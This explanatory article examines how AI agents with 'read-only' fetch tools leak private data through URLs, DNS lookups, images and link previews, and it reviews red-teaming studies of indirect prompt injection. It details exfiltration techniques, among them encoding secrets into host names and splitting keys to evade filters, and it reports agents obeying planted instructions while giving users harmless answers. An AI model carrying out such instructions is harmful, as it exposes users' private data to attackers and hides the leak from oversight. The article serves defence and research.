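# Why read-only web browsing still leaks data for AI agents

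## What "read-only" promises and how agents browse

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. Many agents have a tool for opening web pages, which developers call read-only because it does not modify its environment. Opening a page changes neither the page nor anything on the user's side, so it looks harmless. But the agent has to request the page from someone else's computer, and that request is a message the agent partly writes.

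Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail, and the user asks it to summarise a web page. The page contains a passage telling AI systems to open a second page and to include something from the user's correspondence in its address. The assistant does so, then writes a good summary of the first page. It has sent no mail, edited no file and submitted no form, but the second site's server log now contains a line from the user's mail, which the site's owner, a stranger to the user, can read.

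This case is hypothetical, but it relies on ordinary web behavior. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the site the requested URL, which sites commonly record in their analytics and server logs. An attacker who gets a model to request a URL containing a document title or an email address can read that information in the log. The model doesn't have to mention anything private in the chat, and the request may run in the background, when the product loads an embedded image or previews a link, so the user never notices it.

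### The loop, the tools and the private data

A program runs the agent in a loop, either on the user's machine or on the servers of the agent's maker. It gives the model a text containing the maker's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model. After ten rounds the text might hold the request, three emails, a calendar entry and two web pages, and the model can draw on any of it in whatever it writes next, including the arguments of the next tool call.

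Agents do most of their browsing with two tools. A fetch tool takes an address from the agent and retrieves the page there with a GET request, the HTTP message a client uses to ask a server for a page or file. A search tool sends the agent's query to a search provider and returns results, usually titles, addresses and short extracts. In both cases, the model writes the address or query, which is then sent outside the system. A query goes to one search provider, but a fetch request goes to whoever runs the server at the address, and anyone can run a server.

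An agent can have access to private data in several places. Some is in the conversation, since people tell assistants about their health, work and families. Some is in memory, the notes that a product keeps from earlier chats. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, counts those memories as private data, so even a chat assistant with no connected accounts has something to leak. Connected accounts add mail, calendars and company documents, which the agent can bring into the model's text with one tool call. A coding agent can also read the files in a project folder, which sometimes include passwords and access keys.

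### What HTTP means by a safe method

The belief that fetching is harmless has a basis in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. The standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), calls a request method safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. GET is safe, as is HEAD, which asks for information about a page without the page itself. POST, which submits data for the server to process, is not safe, and neither are PUT and DELETE.

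The distinction exists so that software can follow links automatically without doing harm. A crawler building a search index, or a browser loading pages before the user clicks, sends requests that no person has looked at, so following a link must never destroy anything. Fielding and colleagues give the example of web editing software that puts its commands into addresses, so that a link can tell the site to delete a page. They require the site owner to disable such an action for safe methods, because otherwise a crawler that followed every link on the site would carry out the deletions.

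A request can be safe even if the server does something else in response to it. Fielding and colleagues reason that the client did not ask for these side effects and so cannot be held responsible for them. For example, following an advertisement is safe, though it often charges the advertiser's account. Most servers also add a line about the request to an access log after every response, whatever the method, and the request still counts as safe even though the log might grow until the server fails. By the standard's definition, then, the line from the user's mail in the stranger's log is a normal by-product of a safe request.

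Under the definition, reasonable use of a safe method should not cause "any harm", but this seems to mean harm to the server, not harms such as a leaked email. The same sentence also lists loss of property and unusual burden on the server, and the examples around it all concern effects on the server. Fielding and colleagues discuss confidentiality separately, among the security considerations. They write that addresses are meant to be shared, not secured, and that it is unwise to put anything sensitive in one because servers, proxies and browsers log or display them where third parties may see them. They single out software that builds an address from information a user has provided, such as a web form that puts its fields in a GET request. An agent with a fetch tool does much the same, except that it can draw on everything the model has read, not just a few fields the user filled in.

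Agents also differ here from the crawlers the rule was designed for. A crawler mostly requests addresses it found on public pages, and it doesn't hold anyone's email. Its requests contain nothing worth protecting, so people need little protection from it beyond a rule against unwanted changes on the server.

For forms that collect sensitive data, Fielding and colleagues say that developers often prefer POST because it puts the data in the body of the request and usually doesn't change the address. They concede that this means using an unsafe method for what would otherwise be a safe request. A developer who wants to keep a form's contents out of the logs may therefore have to give up the "safe" label.

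*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, June 2026) defines a method that is safe in the same sense as GET but carries a body, so a client can send a long or sensitive query without putting it in the URL. This is useful partly because systems between the client and the server are more likely to log a URL than a body. A QUERY request can contain a whole document and still be as safe as a GET, which shows that "safe" does not limit what the client sends.

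None of this would have helped the user in the opening case. Advice about logs protects people against third parties who see an address in transit or later, and it assumes the user meant to deal with the site at the other end. When a planted passage determines the destination, the recipient is the person who should not have the data, whether it arrives in an address or a request body.

The HTTP rule has shaped warnings as well as crawlers. Fielding and colleagues advise browsers to distinguish safe from unsafe methods when they present actions to a user, so that the user can learn of an unsafe action before it happens. The advice goes back to HTTP/1.0 in the 1990s. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, which reproduces the HTTP/1.0 text, reminds developers that client software represents the user, and that the user should be able to know of any action with an unexpected significance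 "to themselves or others". That principle would call for a warning before a request that sends a line of the user's mail to a stranger, but the convention based on it ties the warning to the method and lets GET and HEAD through without one. This was sensible for a person clicking links, who usually knew which site they were about to contact and had typed whatever went into the address.

### Planted instructions and the lethal trifecta

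The passage that sent the assistant to the second page is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads and the model follows them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the weakness to language models' ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. Models cannot reliably rank instructions by source, because the program joins the user's request and the web page into a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A model that ignores a planted instruction in one run may also follow it in the next, or follow a reworded version, so a developer who has seen it refuse a few times has little evidence that it will keep refusing.

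Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website treats a visitor's text as part of a database command. Both attacks exploit systems that mix trusted and untrusted content in one channel. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its own rules. In "indirect" prompt injection, the instruction arrives through a web page, email or document, and the user may have had no part in it.

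An injected instruction can cause a leak only if the agent also has access to private data and a way to send it out. Willison calls the combination of these two capabilities with exposure to untrusted content the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can then try to make the agent collect the private data and send it. Moving private data to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration, and Willison considers the possible routes nearly limitless. They include any tool that can make an HTTP request, whether to call another service or load an image, and links that the user is invited to click.

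A fetch tool supplies two parts of the trifecta. It brings in untrusted content, because anyone can publish a page, and it communicates outward, because retrieving a page requires sending a request to someone's server. An agent can therefore leak data even without a tool for sending mail. Willison makes this point about Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat, where the fetch tool can both read hostile instructions and leak data through the addresses it visits, and where memories of past chats supply the private data. To prevent such leaks, Anthropic had limited which addresses the tool could open, but Ayush Paul found a gap in the limits and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

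Attackers can also target files instead of memories. Willison reports a demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which a web page posing as an integration guide hid instructions in type one pixel high. Google's Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then had a browser subagent, a helper that operates a web browser for the main agent, visit a malicious site. These were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from real victims, so they show that such attacks are possible in commercial products but not how often anyone has carried them out.

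By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown the same kind of attack, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the ways a model could send data out, even if it had obeyed the attacker.

The trifecta is a combination, so no single tool shows whether an agent has it. A March 2026 post on the blog of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, argues that the risk depends on the whole session, so a tool that searches a user's mail may be safe or dangerous depending on what else the agent can do. Users of the protocol routinely combine tools from several suppliers, none of whom can see the complete set. The protocol lets a supplier label a tool as read-only, but the label covers only whether the tool modifies its environment.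 An agent with an unrestricted fetch tool already has untrusted content and an outward channel, so it has the trifecta if it can also reach private data.

Data can also leak without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether a price quote in a confidential email is reasonable. The agent may well search for the supplier's name, the product and the price to find comparable offers. The search provider then learns who is negotiating with whom and at what price. This can happen whenever an agent has private data and a way to send requests.

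### Changing things and disclosing things

HTTP's safe methods and a tool's read-only label both describe whether an action changes the state of something, such as a file, mailbox, database or account. Whether the action lets someone learn something is a separate question, since change and disclosure can each happen without the other.

| What the agent does | Changes something | Discloses something to an outsider |
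|---|---|---|
| Reads a file on the user's own machine, with a model that also runs there | No | No |
| Deletes a file on the user's own machine | Yes | No |
| Fetches a web page from a stranger's server | No | Yes |
| Sends a mail to someone outside | Yes | Yes |

A check that looks only for changes will stop at a deletion or an outgoing email, but it will treat a web fetch like reading a local file. That is correct if the only concern is whether the action changes something.

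The entry for the fetch is "yes" because every fetch reveals something to the server, even if only that someone wanted this page at this moment. Often that is trivial. Security engineers use the word "egress" for any traffic that leaves the system an agent runs in. Every fetch from an outside server is egress, but only some fetches are exfiltration. Whether a fetch is exfiltration depends on what the agent has put into the address, who runs the server, and what the user would have agreed to share with them. The HTTP method is GET in every case, so it can't be used to identify which fetches are exfiltration.

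Disclosures are also harder for users to notice and undo than changes. A user can see that a file is missing, and can often restore it from a backup or recover a deleted draft from the trash. But when a line of mail ends up in a stranger's server log, the mailbox looks the same as before. The user's only evidence may be one long URL in the agent's record of its tool calls, if the product keeps such a record and the user thinks to read it.

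## What a single GET request tells the server

The fetch tool splits the long URL in the agent's record into parts and uses them at different times, and different people can see each part.

Suppose a user asks an agent how to prune roses, and the model calls its fetch tool with this made-up address:

`https://www.fernleaf.example/guides/pruning?season=spring&zone=8#roses`

The `https` at the front means the tool must use an encrypted connection. The host name, `www.fernleaf.example`, identifies the server. The path, `/guides/pruning`, identifies a page, and the query string after the question mark passes the season and climate zone to the site's software. The fragment after the `#` points to a spot on the page. The model wrote the whole URL, and it may have taken the climate zone from a note in memory about where the user lives.

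The path in a web address doesn't have to match a folder on a disk, even though it looks like one. Fielding and colleagues explain that only the server needs the mapping between an address and whatever is behind it. A site owner can therefore set up a server to accept any path and any query string.

### Looking up the name

Computers find each other by numeric IP address, so the tool first has to turn the host name into one. It queries a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. An internet provider, an employer or a cloud company usually runs the resolver. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it returns the saved address. Otherwise it queries the name server that holds the records for `fernleaf.example`.

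The DNS lookup contains the host name but not the path or the query string. The resolver's operator can see the name and which machine asked for it. The operator of the domain's name server can also see the name, but may not learn which machine asked, because the request usually comes from the resolver's IP address. Traditional DNS is unencrypted, so anyone on the network between the agent and the resolver can read the lookup as well. Newer encrypted versions hide it from the network, but the resolver and the name server still receive the name.

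A domain's owner controls every name under it, and the domain's name server receives queries even for names that don't exist. If a planted instruction gets the model to replace the `www` in an attacker's web address with a customer's surname, the resolver probably won't have a stored answer, so it passes the query on to the attacker's name server. The surname is then in that server's log before the agent has contacted any web server.

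Blocking a request after the DNS lookup is therefore too late, because the lookup has already sent out the host name. Some tools look up a host name to check that its IP address is outside the company's own network before connecting, and some firewalls block web connections but allow DNS traffic. A tool can avoid this leak by checking the name against its rules before looking it up. An organisation can also send the agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The tool then passes the web address to the proxy, which can refuse it without a lookup.

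### Connecting to the server

Once the tool has the IP address, it connects to the server and encrypts the connection with TLS, the protocol behind `https`, before sending the request. During this setup, the server presents a certificate to prove that its operator controls `www.fernleaf.example`. This protects against impostors, but it doesn't show that the operator is honest, because anyone who owns a domain can get a certificate for it.

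Someone watching the network, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot, can see the IP addresses at both ends of an HTTPS connection, the time and the amount of data. They can usually see the host name too, because TLS normally sends it unencrypted when the connection opens. They can't see the path, the query string or the rest of the request. If the address begins with `http://` rather than `https://`, they can read everything.

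The security writer Daniel Miessler (2015), in *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS*, warned developers not to rely on encryption to protect data in URLs. He wrote that encryption covers the query string only on its way to the server, not the copies in logs, and that URLs often reach other sites as referrers. Encryption may also end before the request reaches the site's own machine, because many sites sit behind a gateway, a server that accepts requests for them. Whoever operates the gateway can read the decrypted request. Fielding and colleagues warn that such intermediaries may have access to personal information and are only as trustworthy as the people who run them.

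### The request itself

The message that finally reaches the web server is short. In this version, the notes on the right are not part of the request:

```
GET /guides/pruning?season=spring&zone=8 HTTP/1.1   <- model: path and query string
Host: www.fernleaf.example                          <- model: host name
User-Agent: ExampleAgent/1.0                        <- software: name of the program
Accept: text/html                                   <- software: formats it can read
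Accept-Language: en-GB                              <- software: preferred language
```

The first line of a GET request contains the method, the path and the query string. Headers follow, including a Host header with the host name, since one server may handle several sites. GET requests can also have bodies, but Fielding and colleagues advise clients not to send them unless the server has indicated that it accepts them. A body has no agreed meaning in a GET request, and some servers reject such requests as possible attacks. An ordinary fetch tool therefore puts whatever the model passes to the site in the address.

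The `#roses` is missing because the client doesn't send the fragment to the server, but uses it to scroll to the right spot when the page arrives. Data in a fragment can still leak if the agent uses a full browser, since scripts on the page can read the fragment and send it back in another request. If a redirect sends the browser to a second site, scripts there can read the fragment too, because the browser carries it over to the new address unless the redirect supplies its own. A simple fetch tool that runs no scripts has neither problem.

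### What the software adds

The developer of the fetch tool, not the model, usually decides what the User-Agent and Accept headers contain, but these headers can still reveal something about a person. The sample GET request in Fielding and colleagues' standard has an Accept-Language header that lists English and Māori, and they warn elsewhere that a set of languages may correlate strongly with membership of an ethnic group. A server can also combine header details to recognise the same browser on later visits, which privacy researchers call fingerprinting.

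A browser may also send the Referer header (the misspelling is standard), which gives the address of the page where the client found the link. If that page was an internal document, its address might include a project or account name. Fielding and colleagues advise against sending the header from an encrypted page to a different site unless the page allows it. In such cases, current browsers by default shorten the address to the name of the linking site. A separate call to a fetch tool usually has no previous page, so it sends no referrer.

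Cookies are small pieces of text that a site stores in the browser, which sends them back with later requests. They let the site recognise the browser and, if the user has logged in, the account. An Authorization header also identifies the user, because it contains credentials such as a password or an access token. The browser or tool attaches both automatically, and the model may never see them.

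The server needs an address to send its reply to, so it learns the source IP address from the connection, even though the client doesn't write it in any HTTP header. A home or office address can reveal a city, an internet provider or an employer, but an address in a vendor's data centre reveals little more than which vendor's agent made the request.

The model has more control over the request in a coding agent that can run shell commands, because it can use a program such as curl to write almost any header as well as the address. HTTP sets no fixed limit on header length, so the request can also carry more private data.

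The User-Agent header can affect what the agent reads as well as what it reveals. Servers often use it to tailor responses to the limitations of particular programs, and a hostile site can use it to send planted instructions to agents and a harmless page to everyone else. A user who checked the address in a browser would see only the harmless page. Fielding and colleagues discourage programs from posing as other programs, and posing as an ordinary browser might not protect an agent anyway, because the site could still recognise the vendor's IP addresses.

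### How much fits in one address

Fielding and colleagues recommend that all senders and recipients support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. Each character takes up one byte, but the model can use only 66 characters without special encoding (uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and four punctuation marks). If it uses 64 of them, each character carries 6 bits, so 8,000 characters carry 6,000 bytes, enough for a small file. The host name and punctuation use up a few dozen characters, which hardly changes the total.

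Ordinary text doesn't need this conversion, because the model can copy the letters as they are and replace each space with a hyphen. At about six characters per English word, including the space, an 8,000-character address holds roughly 1,300 words, the length of several emails.

The 8,000 figure is a recommended minimum, and some software accepts less or more. HAProxy, a program that many sites run in front of their web servers, once limited a whole request, headers included, to 4 kilobytes. Willy Tarreau, who works on HAProxy, wrote on a web standards mailing list that this was enough except in very rare cases, and that the developers later raised the limit to 8 and then 16 kilobytes. Ordinary requests are therefore far shorter than the maximum, and an 8,000-character address would have left almost no room for headers under the 8-kilobyte limit. Such limits may stop a very long address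 sent to a legitimate site. An attacker who runs the receiving server can set its limit as high as they like, although the agent's fetch tool may have its own lower limit.

The items most worth stealing are much shorter anyway:

| Item or container | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| A typical email address | 25 characters |
| A secret access key for Amazon's cloud | 40 characters |
| The longest possible host name | 253 characters |
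| The address length that HTTP software should support | at least 8,000 characters |

A single web address could hold 200 of those access keys, so a length limit that allowed ordinary addresses would do little to protect a password.

A host name holds much less data than a full URL, but often enough to leak a secret. It can have up to 253 characters, with at most 63 in each part between dots. Upper and lower case count as the same letter, which leaves letters, digits and hyphens, so each character can conveniently carry 5 bits. If the attacker's domain is as long as `fernleaf.example`, the domain and the extra dots take up 20 characters, and the remaining 233 carry about 145 bytes. An access key that mixes upper and lower case would lose information if the model copied it directly into a host name, but encoded at 5 bits per character it takes 48 characters, which fit in one part. One DNS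 lookup can therefore leak a key, even if the tool never requests the page.

These figures are for a single request. An agent can spread a longer text over many requests, and the order and timing of the requests can carry information too.

### Why the reply comes too late to matter

A server must not act on a request until it has received all of the headers. Whatever the request contains has therefore arrived before the server chooses its reply. If the `fernleaf.example` site has no page on pruning, the server returns a 404 error, which means "not found", and typically writes a line like this in its log:

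```
203.0.113.7 - - [07/Oct/2026:10:15:32 +0000] "GET /guides/pruning?season=spring&zone=8 HTTP/1.1" 404 512 "-" "ExampleAgent/1.0"
```

The server's log line starts with the source IP address and the time. Next comes the request, with the path and query string exactly as the model wrote them, even though the page doesn't exist. After that come the error code, the size of the reply, a dash for the missing referrer, and the name of the agent. The agent might tell the user that it couldn't open the page, which sounds as if nothing had happened.

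The server still receives the path and query string even if the tool stops waiting for the reply, discards the page or scans it for hostile instructions, because these steps come after the request is delivered. Only an earlier failure keeps the path and query string from the server, such as the server refusing the connection or the tool rejecting its certificate. Even then, the lookup has already revealed the host name. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client may automatically repeat the GET request, and the same data might then appear in the log twice.

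Fielding and colleagues say that operators should delete IP addresses and user-supplied query strings from their logs once they no longer need them for purposes such as security. They add that removing personal details from individual entries is generally not enough, because comparing the entries with other records can often reveal whose they are. An honest site might follow this advice, but many sites also use outside analytics services, which may receive the address as well. If the service relies on a script in the page, a full browser will run it, but a simple fetch tool won't.

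A server can also answer with a redirect, which most clients follow automatically, making a new lookup, connection and request to the second site. The first server chooses the new address and can copy the old query string into it. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites support redirects, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A user who approved the original address may never have seen the one it redirects to.

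### Requests that come from somewhere else

So far the fetch tool has sent every request, but other software can send one because of something the agent wrote. The same address can reach a site in several ways, and the details around it vary:

| How it happens | Who sends the request | What the site typically receives besides the address |
|---|---|---|
| An agent operates the browser on the user's machine | The user's browser | The user's IP address, browser details and any cookies the browser holds for the site |
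| An agent calls a fetch tool on the vendor's servers | The vendor's servers | The vendor's IP address and the tool's user agent, usually without the user's cookies |
| A reply or email contains an image from the site | Usually the user's browser or mail program | The user's IP address and program details, sometimes a referrer or cookies |
| A chat message contains a link to the site | Often the chat company's servers | The chat company's IP address and the name of its preview bot |

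A fetch tool that runs on the user's own machine, as in many coding agents, sends the site the user's IP address but usually no browser cookies. If the software already has a stored copy of the page, it may not contact the site.

A request from the vendor's servers identifies the user less clearly, but it is also harder for the user's employer to detect. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a demonstration of data theft through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, is labeled "service-side" because the data left from OpenAI's servers. A company monitoring its own network would not have seen the request.

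Images work differently because a program has to request them to display them. If a model's reply contains a reference to an image on another site, the user's browser may fetch it as soon as the reply appears. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting this leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. That May, Microsoft changed Bing Chat so that it generally no longer loaded images. OpenAI added its first protections in December, but Rehberger later found ways around them and places where they were missing, including the iOS app. He counts dozens of similar vulnerabilities in AI products since then.

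The request can also come long after the agent has finished. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses a report by the security company PromptArmor, which found that these emails could contain images from other sites, and that the leak happened when the user opened the message. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. A successful attack could leak such a link and let the attacker download the file, so a short address could expose a file far larger than 6,000 bytes.

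Link previews can leak data even when the agent has no fetch tool and nobody opens an email. Slack, Discord and similar apps fetch any link that someone posts to show its title and a picture. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) relayed Rehberger's warning that a chatbot with access to private data could leak it this way. If the bot posts a link with the data in the address, the chat app sends the request. Rehberger noted that apps that post to Slack can switch off previews for their own messages.

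In February 2026, PromptArmor showed that the problem also affected newer agents that people use through messaging apps. Its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a link preview makes the same type of request as a click, so private data in a link leaves as soon as the agent's answer appears in the chat. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Slack and Discord among the affected platforms.

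PromptArmor also set up a public test site that recorded preview requests and the data in them. Users could test their own combination of agent and chat app, then claim an entry in the log to report which agent had caused it. The site also identified the preview bots that made the requests, including Slack's and Telegram's. Because participants volunteered and reported their own agents, the results can show that particular combinations leak, but not how common the problem is.

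The clearest evidence comes from OpenClaw, a popular agent that people often use through Telegram. With the default Telegram settings, link previews sent data to the test site. When the user turned off link previews in OpenClaw's configuration and repeated the test, the data stopped arriving.

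## How a planted instruction turns a fetch into a leak

Several ordinary things have to happen before a planted instruction leaks data. The agent has to read the instruction and have access to private data, the model has to write some of that data into a URL, and the fetch tool has to request that URL. A different check could catch the problem at each point, but a check for changes would miss it because none of this modifies anything that belongs to the user.

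### From the poisoned page to the server log

The agent may read the instruction on a page the user asked about, or in text its software added automatically. Many assistants fetch any link that appears in a chat and give the model the page's title and description. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction that arrives this way an implicit prompt injection, because the user neither requested the text nor saw it. The attacker doesn't have to own the site, since a compromised advertising network or a visitor's comment can put the text on a trusted page.

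A scanner that examines incoming text could catch the instruction at this point, but this is difficult. Radware notes that SQL injection attacks follow a limited set of patterns, while people can phrase an instruction to a model in endless ways, so the scanner needs something like a language model of its own. Radware also recommends stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, which would remove white text on a white background but not a visible instruction. A check for changes made by the agent would find nothing wrong, because the agent has only read a page.

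If the private data isn't already in the model's context, the planted instruction can direct the model to search a connected account, such as a mailbox. The mailbox's permission check will pass because the user has allowed this agent to read mail. Radware suggests giving agents separate permissions for reading and acting. This would help only if the organisation counted a web fetch as acting, but a system that sorts tools by whether they change things would count it as reading.

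Next, the model writes the address. Software could compare the address with the private data in the model's text, or track what led the model to make the request. Lan and colleagues propose the second approach, called taint tracking. The system would mark all text from the web as untrusted when it arrives, and the mark would carry over to any tool call that the text influenced. If a marked call was about to use the network, the system could block it or ask the user. They did not build this, and it is harder to do with a language model than with an ordinary program, because any word in the model's text can influence anything it writes next. A check for changes can't catch the leak at this step, since the model has only produced text.

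The program running the agent then decides whether to run the fetch tool. Permission systems usually apply their checks at this point, and one that checks only whether a tool changes anything lets the fetch run. A check on the destination could have blocked the request to the stranger's server, and a check on the contents might have found the user's data in the query string.

Lan and colleagues compare the agent to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The user allowed the agent to use the network but gave the page's author no such permission. The page's author can still use the agent's permission by getting the model to follow the planted instruction.

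The attacker's server logs the request. That log entry may be the only lasting change, and the attacker wants it there. The agent then answers the user. Some products check this answer for leaked data, but it may be an accurate summary of the page with nothing private in it.

### The *Silent Egress* experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay built a testbed to measure how often this sequence runs to the end. It ran entirely on their own machines and included a simple assistant, a server for malicious pages and a second server that recorded any data sent to the attacker. The assistant used Qwen2.5 7B, a small, openly available Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The assistant's input contained made-up sensitive data, such as an access key, and the user always made the same harmless request to summarize a page.

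The experiment varied where the instruction appeared on the page (title, description, body or link text), whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction told the model to send the data in one request or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, for 480 runs in total.

A request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. The paper's summary gives about 89%, which matches the figure for redirected pages. The assistant never contacted the attacker's server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the planted instructions caused the requests. When the assistant sent everything at once, it made little difference where the instruction was planted. The attack worked every time from the title, the body and the link text, and in 29 of 30 direct runs from the description.

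The study compared the text the user saw with the traffic the assistant sent. In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer was harmless and the data left only through the network, so a monitor that checked only the answer would have missed those leaks.

Splitting the data made the leak harder to spot but less reliable. The figures below come from adding up the published results for each combination:

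| | Data in one request | Data split into four |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 240 |
| Runs in which a request reached the attacker | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) |
| Runs in which the first request contained sensitive data | 97% | 26% |

Lan and colleagues highlight a 73% reduction in single-request leakage, from 97% to 26%. When the key is split across several requests, each piece might be only four characters long and look like the harmless codes that many sites put in their addresses. A filter that searches each request for a complete key won't find one, and the attacker can join the pieces later. The model was more likely to fail at sending the key in pieces, probably because it had to track them over several tool calls.

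The 73% figure describes how visible the leak was in the first request, so it doesn't mean that 73% less data got out. Lan and colleagues define a separate measure for runs in which all four pieces arrived, but don't report it in their tables. They also report that 16% of split runs had sensitive data in at least one of the first three requests, which can't be right as defined because they give 26% for the first request alone.

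### Instructions to the model and controls on the network

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with the instruction in the body of the page and the data in one request. They ran each defence 30 times:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A rule telling the model never to follow instructions from web content | 67% | 67% |
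| Markers around web content that label it as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The rule and the markers together | 57% | 57% |
| A list of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| A filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| A filter for words such as "password" in the address | 23% | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking strings, which are often access keys | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The rule and the markers work only if the model follows them, and they did poorly. The rule stopped a third of the attacks, and the markers alone stopped none. Adding the markers to the rule reduced leaks from 20 to 17 out of 30, which could easily be chance. With the list of permitted domains, the model still tried to send the data every time, but the software refused each request. Such a refusal works whether or not the model has been deceived.

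However, the test was easy for the network controls. The attacker's domain was deliberately one that no sensible allowlist would include, and the allowlist had only four entries, three of them belonging to an imaginary company. An agent confined to those four domains could hardly browse the web. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path that contained certain words, including "collect", which appears in the paths of the testbed's own examples of leaking requests. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could go through a compromised site or a redirect on a permitted one.

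The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret. A filter on outgoing requests acts after the model has decided to make one, so it shouldn't affect how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 30 in 30 runs to 7 with the word filter and to none with the random-string filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model would know about it. These two rows are therefore weak evidence that content filters work, although the difference between the rule and the domain list is clear.

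### Whether the result carries over to larger models

The testbed favoured the attacker in several ways. The sensitive data was already in the model's text, the standing instructions did little more than explain the tool format, and the assistant passed on the page's contents without removing hidden parts. Lan and colleagues still call their success rates a lower bound, because they used simple instructions that a skilled attacker could improve. Both points are fair, so the 88% could be too high or too low for a given product and can't serve as an estimate for any.

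Lan and colleagues didn't test commercial models, to avoid breaching the vendors' terms of service. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable, since a model that follows instructions closely and uses tools reliably may also carry out an attacker's instructions more reliably. That is plausible, but training can also teach a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, and other studies suggest that this training matters more than size.

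*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested one attack on more than two dozen models. The agent had a fetch tool, which the paper calls a web search tool, that retrieved the text of a page at an address the agent supplied. It could also search an internal company database that held a secret about a fictional project. The user asked for a summary of a blog post that contained a Wikipedia excerpt and an instruction in white text on a white background. To succeed, the attack needed the model to look up the secret, put it in an address and request that address. This took more steps than the attack in *Silent Egress*, where the data was already in the model's text.

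Rall and colleagues started with 89 differently worded attacks and made 12 versions of each, counting the original. Some versions rephrased, shortened or translated the text into Hindi, while others encoded it, replaced words with emoji or inserted invisible characters. Each model faced all 1,068 combinations once, with no defences beyond its own training. A selection of the results:

| Model | Parameters | Attacks that succeeded |
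|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | not published | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 70.6 billion | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 685 billion | 1.9% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 406 billion | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not published | 0.0% |

Rall and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its success rate. Models from the same company tended to score alike, and they credit OpenAI's low rates to training that teaches a model to rank instructions by source, though their experiment didn't test that explanation. A score of 0.0% means only that none of these 1,068 attempts worked, and they note that repeating an attack can raise its chance of success.

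The original wordings worked best, succeeding in more than 12% of attempts across all models, and nearly every alteration reduced the success rate. No model followed an instruction written in binary, and even small models resisted Base64, a common text encoding that had worked well in the past. Rall and colleagues point out that alterations could still help an attacker get past a filter, which their agent didn't have. Several of the most effective wordings had been public since at least 2023.

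Tests on newer models give lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models. *Silent Egress* used a model from the Qwen family, so its results may be weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

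An attacker can also try more than once. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. A planted page can stay online for months, and every agent that reads it gives the attacker another attempt.

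Attack success also depends on the kind of agent. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried 140 handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they operated a browser, and none succeeded. The same two models followed planted instructions up to 100% of the time in a test that attacked coding agents through skills, which are add-on instructions the agents load. Saban concludes that developers have trained models to resist attacks in the browser, a frequent target, but that this resistance doesn't extend to other settings. A coding agent with a fetch tool could therefore be easier to attack than the browser results suggest.

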